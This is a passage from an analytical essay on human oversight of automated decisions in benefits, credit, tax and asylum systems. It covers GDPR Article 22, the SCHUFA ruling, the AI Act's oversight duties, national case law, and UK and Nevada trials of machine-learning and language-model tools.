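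There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need a statute, because a benefit is not a contract and someone who depends on the money is hardly free to refuse consent. Since 2017, a German statute has allowed a computer to issue a whole tax assessment unless there is a reason for an official to look at the return, such as an entry by the taxpayer in the free-text box. Decisions that use health data, as Ruth Hallam's would, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

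When a company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 22 lets the statute set the safeguards for statutory schemes, but the Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that these must include at least the same rights. The intervention comes after the decision, at the person's request, so in practice it is an appeal inside the agency. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the processing. In a 2025 judgment about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that this requires an intelligible explanation of how the program used the person's data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

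The GDPR does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. European data protection authorities addressed this in joint guidelines, which the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, used as the starting point for its draft guide *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a profile without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

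Two Michigan officials found Michelle Davison guilty of fraud because she had not answered a questionnaire. If European law had applied, their decision would probably not have counted as made by a person under that test.

If the human involvement is genuine, Article 22 and its special rights do not apply, while the ordinary duties to give reasons and allow an appeal remain. That is reasonable when somebody has considered the case. But if an agency successfully passes off a formality as a human decision, the claimant loses the special rights even though nobody has properly considered the case, which is the situation those rights are meant for.

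### The SCHUFA judgment

OQ, the woman who gave the 2023 case its name, had applied for a loan. The lender refused after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German company that uses statistics to score people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ sued.

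The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that she might be left without legal protection. SCHUFA knew the weights but said it made no decision, and the bank made the decision without knowing the weights. The court therefore asked the EU court whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice agreed that producing a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a person gets a loan. The article requires a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effects were significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.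 A narrower reading would have let companies avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the person never objects. A national law that permits such scoring must comply with the GDPR's general principles, and the organisation in charge must be able to demonstrate compliance.

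The judges examined the scoring step, where no person was involved, and did not examine what the bank's employees did. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about how strongly the score affected the bank's decision. They therefore did not need to define meaningful human involvement or state how strong the effect has to be. "Almost all cases" describes the facts that the Wiesbaden court reported and does not set a minimum.

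### A caseworker who nearly always accepts the score

Suppose a national fraud unit scores benefit claims and sends the scores to municipal offices, where caseworkers stop payments on nearly all claims marked high-risk. This is close to the SCHUFA case, so the scoring would very likely be a decision in its own right. The unit would then need a statute with safeguards to continue scoring, even if a caseworker signed off afterwards.

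If the same agency calculates the score and decides the claim, the comparison is less exact. A gap in protection is less of a concern because the agency holds both the weights and the file, so the claimant knows whom to ask. A court could still treat the score as the decision, since a score can determine the outcome whoever employs the caseworker. It could also find that the caseworker's acceptance was a token gesture and that the whole procedure was therefore automated.

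A finding that caseworkers "nearly always" follow a score does not show how much the score changed their decisions. Suppose caseworkers stop payment in 95 of every 100 claims marked high-risk. If colleagues who had not seen the scores would have stopped 93 of the same claims, the scores may have changed very little. If the colleagues would have stopped 55, the scores changed at least 40 results. The caseworkers' acceptance rate is 95 per cent in both situations, and the published finding in SCHUFA covers only the acceptance rate.

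The agency could reasonably object that a rule against high agreement penalises agencies for using accurate software. If a program is right 97 times in 100, careful caseworkers will accept about 97 of its results. An agency that feared the courts might encourage a few overrides for show, which would mostly turn right results into wrong ones. The SCHUFA test is better used to identify offices that need a closer look than to prove that their caseworkers are not deciding.

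### Has Article 22 changed?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have changed Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would move away from a general ban.

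The member states, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, did not accept all of this. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early Council draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the clarification about contracts in its recitals. It added that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

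Legislators had not adopted any change to Article 22 by November 2026. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a report on a trade union institute's study of the package, describes Parliament as still discussing the proposal.

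The contract amendment would matter little to benefit claimants, whose cases do not depend on a contract. The package's changes to people's right of access to their data could matter more, because people use this right to find out how an organisation decided about them. The Commission's proposal would make it easier for organisations to refuse requests made for another purpose, such as collecting evidence for a dispute. The Council's May draft is narrower, but one recital treats a request as excessive if the person deliberately intends to burden public authorities. An agency that receives hundreds of similar requests after a scandal might be tempted to conclude that they were meant as a burden.

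### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design and use of certain systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, or to help examine asylum and visa applications. Systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks can be excluded from this category, unless they profile people.

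Software that merely executes rules written by people is not AI under the Act, so the Act would not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt. Both processed personal data, however, and Article 22 would have covered their automatic decisions. The Australian aged care program, which used statistically fitted weights, would be a borderline case under the Act.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The system must be supplied to its user in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly with systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers.

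The provider of a system, usually the company that developed it, and the deployer, for example a benefits agency, have different duties. The provider must build in the means of oversight or specify what the deployer must arrange. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. A deployer that is a public body must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe its oversight arrangements in the assessment.

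These duties are more specific than Article 22, but none requires an overseer to reach her own view of a case. An official can remain aware of automation bias, have a button to reject the output, and still accept every result because she has 80 files to finish. The Polish caseworkers also had an override function, and many doubted the software. Article 14 would have required better information for them, and the duty to support overseers might have covered their lack of time. The Act does not expressly address their fear of having to explain a disagreement to a supervisor.

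Public bodies do not yet have to comply with the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), Parliament approved a set of simplifications in June. The EU adopted this part of its package on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties for systems such as benefit scoring now start in December 2027. The 2024 Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to adapt systems already in use, and the Commission's proposal for the postponement kept that date. Until then, a claimant whose agency already uses a scoring system must rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

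### Regulators' definitions of meaningful involvement

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its draft guide for consultation in March 2025 and planned a revised version for later that year. It wrote the guide for people who design or carry out human review, and organised it around the assessor, the technology, the work process and the organisation's management. The regulator asks, for example, whether assessors have more information than the algorithm, whether they can correct its data and how they can overrule it. It warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to decide which factors are relevant.

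Its examples show what it expects a person to add. An algorithm might flag an unusually large amount as fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma, or treat an empty address field as suspicious when the authorities are keeping the address secret to protect the person. The regulator also admits that people can be biased, may struggle to weigh many factors at once, and make judgements that are harder to explain than a score. An interviewer who finds a candidate weak may doubt herself if the software has given him a 9.

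The guide is more optimistic about rule-based programs. It considers that organisations can generally arrange meaningful intervention well for them, because people can understand the rules. The Michigan and Australian cases suggest otherwise. Investigators could understand income averaging, but they confirmed its results because the method was official policy.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls human oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible positive impact, such as preventing harm (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). The EDPS also proposes that organisations should presume a system is operating on its own where operators rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that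 police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to classify suspects' risk of reoffending, where officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation, so the presumption is advice about design and does not shift the burden of proof.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions mostly took effect in February 2026, replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not otherwise define the phrase, but ministers may make regulations describing cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

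| | What makes the person's part meaningful | What someone checking it must examine |
|---|---|---|
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Assessors can weigh all relevant factors, including ones the program ignores, and reject its output | Information, workload, authority and training |
| EDPS | Active involvement improves the decisions | Results with and without the person |
| UK Act of 2025 | No full definition; the extent of profiling must be considered | How much of the decision came from the profile |

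These definitions give different answers for the Polish job centres. Under the Dutch guide, it counts in the caseworkers' favour that they had met the job seekers and had the power to change a profile, but their lack of time counts against them. Under the British test, leaving nearly all the profiles unchanged would count against them, although they had supplied most of the answers that produced each profile. It is unclear whether their involvement met the EDPS's definition, because nobody measured whether they improved the results.

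The Dutch approach is easier for a single claimant to use, because a court can find out how the work was organised. But this establishes only that the assessor could have thought independently. The EDPS's definition comes closer to what matters, which is whether people correct errors, but evidence of improvement can be found only by looking at many cases.

The definition matters less in the UK than in the EU. British organisations may now generally automate significant decisions, provided that they inform the person, let them comment, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive information such as health data. A British agency that admits to automating a decision therefore mostly takes on some extra duties, whereas an EU agency needs one of the exceptions. This gives British agencies less reason to disguise automated decisions,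 but it also makes it harder for British claimants to prevent them. The ministers' power could clarify the law, but it could also let a government declare its own procedures sufficiently human.

### Germany and Italy

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Ruth Hallam's agency may waive the income limit in cases of hardship, so under section 35a a program could not refuse her on its own. It could perhaps approve claims from people whose income is plainly below the limit and send the rest to an official.

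The restriction is narrower than it looks, because a margin of assessment exists only where courts accept an authority's own evaluation, as they largely do with examination marks. Deciding whether someone can work full time requires medical judgement, but German courts normally review such questions in full, so section 35a would not require a person to decide them. Benefits law has its own rule, section 31a of Social Code Book X, which lets an authority fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider significant facts the person has supplied that the automatic procedure would miss.

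Section 35a also does not cover decisions in which an official signs whatever the program proposes, because they are not fully automated. German courts review these decisions under the law on discretion, and will annul one if the official had discretion and did not use it. The reasons for a discretionary decision should show what the authority took into account. The authority may add to them during the court case, but it may not invent considerations where there were none. A letter that states the income figure and never mentions hardship is therefore strong evidence for Ruth Hallam that the official did not use her discretion, even if nobody questions the official.

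Italian judges developed their rules from a dispute about teachers. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used a program with fixed rules to assign teachers to posts. Some were sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got places nearer home, and nobody could explain why. In April 2019 (judgment 2270), the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that agencies may use such programs and called them beneficial for routine mass procedures. But it treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form, which must be open to the public and to full review by the courts.

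In December 2019 (judgment 8472) the same court set out three principles. People must be able to know that an algorithm is in use and understand how it works; the algorithm must not be the only basis of the decision, so that a person can check, confirm or reject the result; and it must not discriminate. The judges also held that a software company's interest in secrecy could not prevent people from learning how the algorithm works. SCHUFA had insisted on such secrecy in OQ's case. Italy wrote the principles into its 2023 public procurement code, and a 2025 law on AI provides that the person remains solely responsible for the decision in public administration.

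The Italian approach is better suited to systemic errors than the German one. Robodebt's averaging involved no discretion, so section 35a would have allowed full automation if a statute permitted it. An Italian court would have treated the division by 26 as a legal rule and checked it against the benefits statute. Requiring that a person be able to reject the result would have helped less, because that person would probably have applied the averaging policy too.

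### A letter that nobody decided to send

Requiring a human mind behind a decision can also work against the citizen. Mr Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed the tax office more than a million dollars, including interest. In December 2014 he received a letter stating that he could settle by paying about $839,000, including estimated interest, by the end of January. He borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then demanded more than $300,000 in further interest, explaining that an official had produced the letter by entering details into a template and had not meant to waive anything.

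In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so there was no decision to waive the interest. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that it was unfair for an agency to avoid being held to its own letter by proving that none of its officials had thought about it.

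The majority's reasoning has some appeal, because officials sometimes send the wrong template and the public should not have to pay for every slip. But the taxpayer could not know what the official had in mind, whereas the agency controlled both the template and the evidence about it. German law interprets a notified decision as its recipient could reasonably understand it, so a German court would probably have started from the words of the letter.

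If, under the ruling, refusals that no person has considered are not decisions, claimants may be unable to use procedures that allow challenges only to "decisions". Many Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official. These provisions settle who is responsible, but they do not establish that anyone considered the case.

### Visa officers' spreadsheets

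Canada's Federal Court has mostly declined to ask how much an official relied on software. Visa officers in the immigration department use Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' details in rows and supplies standard wording for refusals. The department maintains that Chinook does not use AI or make decisions.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian who wanted a work permit to start a lift and escalator business argued that software had decided his case. Justice Brown found that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input but a visa officer had made the decision. He considered the software irrelevant to procedural fairness and said the decision had to be reasonable, whatever tools the officer had used. In *Ocran v Canada* (2022), the court did not accept that using Chinook was unfair in itself. Evidence in that case showed that the department does not keep officers'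 Chinook spreadsheets, so any notes they do not copy to the main file are lost.

Under this approach, the court does not have to reconstruct the officer's thoughts, and it can also review bad decisions made without software. Since *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), Canadian judges have examined whether the reasons justify the result given the evidence, and they regularly set aside refusals whose stock phrases do not fit the file.

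A stock phrase can fit a file that nobody read. An officer who ticks "insufficient ties to the home country" for 50 applicants in an hour will be right about some of them, and those refusals will look reasonable. If no officer reads the files, applicants with weak cases lose only a hearing that would probably have failed. Applicants whose strongest evidence is on page 40 may lose a case they could have won, and they have to discover for themselves that it was missed before a judge will help them. The problem would get worse if software wrote reasons to suit each file.

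### A signature is easy to prove

The problem is older than computers. In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum prices for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents complained that he had signed the order without considering the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants could sift the evidence for him. After the case returned to the lower court, lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how much of the record he had studied. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that the lower court should not have allowed this questioning, because courts should respect an official's reasoning as they respect a judge's.

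The agents therefore had a right to a decision-maker who had considered their case, but no practical way to show that he had not. Later American law allows such questioning in exceptional cases, such as when there are strong signs of bad faith. The courts' reluctance makes sense, since officials could otherwise spend much of their time testifying about old files, and few could recall one refusal among thousands. Those who did remember would also have an incentive to say they had been thorough.

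Under the GDPR, the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the claimant does not have to prove that nobody thought about her case. In Amsterdam, four drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts after software had flagged suspected fraud. A lower court accepted Uber's explanation that its staff examined such cases, but in 2023 the appeal court found, for three of the four drivers, that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The rule on proof also applies to public bodies.

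A court should not treat an employee's name in the record as proof that a person made the decision. In Michigan's logs, an employee's user name could mean only that someone had typed in a form.

### Evidence a court could demand

A court can ask for records of what an official did and compare them with what an independent decision would have required, although it cannot observe what the official was thinking.

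| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents the official opened, and for how long | That nobody looked at the payslips | Whether someone who opened them considered them |
| The official's own view, entered before she saw the output | That she had an independent view, and whether the output changed it | Whether she took trouble over a first entry that did not count |
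| Written powers, performance targets and the steps an override requires | Whether she could change the result, and at what cost to herself | Whether she used the power |
| Decisions by other officials on a random sample, without the output | How strongly the output influences the office as a whole | What happened in the claimant's case |
| The refusal letter beside other refusals from the same week | That identical reasons went to people in different situations | Whether varied wording reflects real attention |

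Simple arithmetic can sometimes be enough to cast doubt on a claim that an official reviewed a file. If she closed 120 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she had under four minutes for each, and a letter stating that she had carefully examined 60 pages of medical evidence would be hard to believe. Software makes this check easier than paper did, because it can record which files she opened and when, without anyone having to question her. The agency could prevent the check by deleting the records or never creating them, and a court that places the burden of proof on the agency should then decide against it.

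Such records are much better evidence of inattention than of attention. An official who knows that the agency is timing her can leave the file open without reading it. Measuring staff so closely is also intrusive and may teach them to produce good logs instead of good decisions, much as the Board of Veterans' Appeals reported good accuracy scores.

Comparisons across many cases are harder to fake, but they do not settle individual ones. In the earlier example, caseworkers who saw the scores stopped 95 of 100 payments, and their colleagues without scores would have stopped 55. If those 55 are all among the 95, the score accounts for the other 40, or 42 per cent of the stopped payments. Any one claimant picked at random from the 95 would therefore probably have lost the payment anyway. If a court required claimants to prove on the balance of probabilities that the score caused their loss, it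 would reject all 95 claims, although 40 would be right. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a claimant need not prove this, because it is enough that the score played a determining role in how the agency decides. Judges have yet to settle whether changing 40 of 95 results would qualify.

If the agency fails to prove meaningful involvement and has no statute to rely on, it has breached Article 22. The person may complain to the data protection authority and claim compensation for damage, but whether the benefits decision itself must be set aside depends largely on national law. A German court that finds the official never considered hardship would annul the refusal of Ruth Hallam's claim and leave the agency to decide again, and an official could then weigh her hardship properly and still refuse.

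## AI that selects or summarises the case: benefits, asylum and appeals

An official who decides Ruth Hallam's case again will work from what the agency provides. Software may already have chosen which claims reach an official, summarised an interview the official would otherwise have read, or drafted the ruling. The agency can still truthfully promise that a person decides. MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules, but the newer systems that select or summarise cases are statistical. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past claims. The UK Home Office and the state of Nevada use large language models, which generate text.

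### Choosing which claims to check

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began checking existing claims through a programme called Targeted Case Review. According to *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023), the department asks claimants for evidence and interviews them, usually for about 90 minutes, and suspends their benefit if they do not take part. *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, a Polish Express article about research at the University of York, reports that claimants have 14 days to send the documents, some of which may be years old.

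The programme began with seven members of staff, had 3,100 by April 2024 and then added about 2,600 people employed by a contractor, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). As it grew, a smaller share of reviews found anything wrong. Of the first 25,000 or so, 30.4 per cent revealed an overpayment. In 2024–25 reviewers found 20 per cent of claims incorrect, although the department had expected 24 per cent, and the York researchers now give a figure of 21 per cent. The department probably started with the most doubtful claims, whereas a programme that reviews over a million claims a year has to include many that look ordinary. Stevens explains in *DWP's Targeted Case Review* that the programme built on earlier checks of 900,000 awards that officials had made during the pandemic, when the usual verification was relaxed.

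In November 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said the model helps staff set priorities and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. A spokesperson promised that a member of DWP staff would always make the decisions. Some of the model's criteria will remain secret, which makes it harder for fraudsters to adapt but also prevents claimants from learning why the department picked them. Automated selection predates this model. Tomlinson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a system proposed which claims to review and that it was unclear how it chose them.

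The promise about staff covers only the last step, after the claimant has had two weeks to find her papers under threat of losing her income. On the York researchers' figure, 79 of every 100 people go through this only to show that the department was paying them correctly. If the interviews still last 90 minutes, a million reviews a year would mean nearly 1.2 million hours of interviews with these people. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review. Jed Meers told the press that people who were paid correctly still face weeks of stress to prove it.

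The department has a strong reason to check claims, however, because it overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3 per cent of benefit spending. It credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion so far. Claimants also benefit if the department finds an overpayment before it grows into a debt they cannot repay. If the model raised the share of reviews that find an error from 21 to 42 per cent, the department could find the same number of errors by reviewing half as many people.

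In October 2026 an opposition MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of the referrals were justified, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as age and sex. The department answered that it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The answer is compatible with the trial, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But the department gave no rates, so the MP could not judge whether its models treat groups of claimants fairly.

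### The claims that never arrive

A reviewer who sees only the claims a model selects can recognise its false alarms, but not the errors in claims it did not select, because she never sees them. Even an excellent reviewer may therefore be unable to tell her manager whether the model finds most of the errors or hardly any.

An older DWP model shows that a good result can be misleading. Since May 2022, the department has used machine learning to screen requests for advances, which new Universal Credit claimants can ask for before their first regular payment. An employee examines the requests that the model rates as high-risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes the model as about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

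Suppose that 2 per cent of 100,000 requests are fraudulent and the model flags 5,000 requests. At three times the random rate, 6 per cent of the flagged requests, or 300, are fraudulent. The other 1,700 fraudulent requests are among the 95,000 that no reviewer examines. In general, the share of all errors that reaches a reviewer is

*share of cases flagged* × *how many times better than random the flags are*

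which here is 5 per cent × 3, or 15 per cent. A reviewer who caught every fraud she saw would therefore have an overall catch rate of 15 per cent.

To make this calculation, an agency needs to know how common errors are among all claims, and the only reliable way to find out is to examine some at random. The DWP does this for advances by mixing a random control group in with the flagged requests. It does not tell its employees which requests are which or show them a risk rating. This also removes one source of automation bias, because employees cannot follow a score they do not see. Healey said the new trial would operate under existing safeguards. If these include random cases, the department will be able to estimate how much the new model misses.

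The department found that 20 per cent of the Universal Credit claims it selected for review were incorrect, compared with 24 per cent of a random sample it tested for its national statistics. It objects to this comparison because the random sample counts any error of 10 pence or more, whereas the reviews look for larger sums. The objection is fair, but it means that the two rates cannot show whether selection helped.

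Past selection can also distort the data a new model learns from. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers examined 500 claims from the first group and 100 from the second. They would find about 100 errors in the first and 20 in the second. If developers treated the unreviewed claims as correct, the first group would seem five times as prone to error, and the model would again select more of its claims for review.

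A model built to find overpayments would not lead reviewers to people who are underpaid. Underpayments caused by official error rose to £1.2 billion in 2024–25, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. About £3.7 billion more went unpaid because claimants had not reported changes, such as a disability getting worse. The committee criticised the department for concentrating on the causes of claimants' errors instead of its own. Flawed official guidance, not an algorithm, had led the department to wrongly record 26,000 carers as overpaid, and it expected to spend about two years going through 200,000 cases to find them.

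### Older claimants and foreign nationals

An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in which claimants the advances model referred, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department published a detailed analysis for the first time in July 2025. Claimants aged 45 and over were more likely to be flagged than those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were less often correct. Non-UK nationals were flagged more often than UK nationals, but employees rejected flagged requests at the same rate in both groups.

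The National Audit Office describes both older claimants and foreign nationals as over-referred. The evidence is strong for older claimants, because the model raised more false alarms about them, but weaker for foreign nationals. If fraudsters submitted 2 per cent of requests under British names and 4 per cent of those under foreign ones, a model that worked equally well for both might flag 4 and 8 per cent, and be right half the time in each group. This would produce the pattern the DWP found without any flaw in the model. An honest foreign claimant would still be about twice as likely as an honest British one to have to explain herself. The department also counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses the request, so wrongful refusals caused by employees' prejudice would count as correct flags.

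The department concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination but said it would retrain the model. It said flagged requests approved by an employee took a median of only one extra day. A day matters to people without money for food, though it is far less serious than months without pay in Michigan. Of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, the department could test only age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. The York researchers fear that the new trial could repeat the earlier disparities with a far heavier burden, since claimants would face a full review instead of a one-day delay.

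Similar technology is easier to defend when a flag brings help. The DWP also uses machine learning to spot child maintenance arrangements that may break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. It estimates that this keeps 715 more cases a month out of arrears and saves the time of 49 full-time staff, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. A parent flagged by mistake presumably loses little more than the time of a phone call. But if the model misses a struggling family, the harm goes unseen, as it does when a model misses an underpaid claimant.

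### Summarising an asylum interview

People who claim asylum in the UK explain in an interview why they fear returning home. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and a Home Office decision-maker has to read it. The department's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense the transcript.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials of the tool in 2024. The department chose two decision-making units because they were available. In the first trial, 60 decision-makers used summaries and 15 did not; in the second, 45 did and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those who had a summary spent about 49 minutes per case reviewing the transcript, compared with about 72 minutes for those without, a saving of 23 minutes or 32 per cent. The decision-makers recorded these times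 themselves.

Technical specialists read every summary before anyone used it and removed from the trial the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then compared a sample of decisions and found that quality reviewers upheld similar shares in both groups. Because the faulty summaries had been removed, the comparison could not show how many of them decision-makers would have caught, which is the main question about using the tool without this check.

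The comparison was also too small to detect modest harm. Even if the reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and upheld about 90 per cent, a gap of up to seven percentage points between the groups could have arisen by chance. The Home Office acknowledged that the trials were small and called for a larger evaluation after any rollout.

Only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23 per cent of users who were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure critics often quote, were six people. Twenty of the 26 said that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave the right amount of information. None of the 11 decision-makers whom the evaluators interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision. That is mildly reassuring, although people usually cannot say how a fact they never read would have affected them.

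### Why a proper check takes as long as reading

In an invented case, Selam tells her interviewer on page 6 of the transcript that police in her country once held her for two days. On page 38 she mentions that they searched her mother's house after she had fled. The second fact matters more for whether she would be safe today. The AI summary includes the detention and omits the search.

The decision-maker would see nothing wrong in the summary. If it had misstated the length of the arrest, she could have checked the transcript, provided the summary told her where to look. The tool's designers left out such references during the trial to keep the technology simple, and some users said this limited the time they saved. References would make false statements quick to check, but they would not reveal omissions. She would have to read to page 38 to find this one and to the end to rule out others.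 That would take the original 72 minutes, plus the few she spent on the summary.

The minister, Alex Norris, said in a written answer in April 2026, when the tool came into regular use, that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that nobody requires caseworkers to check the tool's output against the source. Both can be true, since an official may read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. But the minister's rule makes the tool's 23-minute saving hard to achieve. The Home Office intends the summary partly as a refresher, and it could well save time for someone who read the transcript carefully last month. For someone who has never read it, 23 minutes is about a third of the reading time, and the simplest way to save that much is to skip some of the reading.

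Monitoring could detect faults at a cost, but for live use Norris described ordinary quality checks and a way for staff to give feedback. He did not mention specialists reading every summary. Staff can report only the faults they notice, so their feedback will mostly miss omissions. Alsherif and Deen also write that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool. If so, Selam, who would immediately notice the missing search, cannot correct the summary. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by Open Rights Group, the campaign group for which Alsherif works, adds that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English increases the risk of misunderstanding.

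The Home Office's second tool is less of a problem. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in particular countries, and in a trial it saved 37 minutes a case. Decision-makers have to open the full note. Many colleagues use the same note and experts can correct it, whereas a fault in Selam's summary affects only her and will probably never be noticed.

A legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, concluded that both tools are probably unlawful. Its central argument, as quoted by the immigration law website EIN, is that they produce new text for the decision-maker instead of merely indexing the existing material. The opinion is not a ruling, but courts have considered a similar question. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian minister had relied on a summary of representations he had to consider about a site sacred to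 Aboriginal women. The judges held that he had to know what the representations contained, and Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice". *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) draws on the case but accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page submission. It is more reasonable to expect an asylum official to read 50 pages, particularly when they contain the applicant's own account. The American rule is more favourable to the tool because it allows assistants to sift the evidence for the person who decides.

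### Drafting unemployment rulings in Nevada

In Nevada, a person who loses an unemployment claim can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears both sides and writes a ruling. The Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation began working with Google in September 2023 on a language model to draft these rulings. The software compares the transcript of the video hearing with the documents, the law and earlier cases, and recommends a result with reasons. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a referee who agrees signs the decision, while one who disagrees revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

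Nevada had a serious reason to want the tool. The pandemic left more than 40,000 unemployment appeals waiting, and people could lose their homes before anyone heard their cases. Even a correct ruling fails them if it arrives a year late. However, the department had reduced the backlog to under 5,000 by autumn 2024 without the tool. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* explains that the backlog had subsided by March 2026, when the tool was about to launch. The tool's planned cost had meanwhile reached $2.6 million. A future recession could bring the backlog back, but the emergency that prompted the tool had passed.

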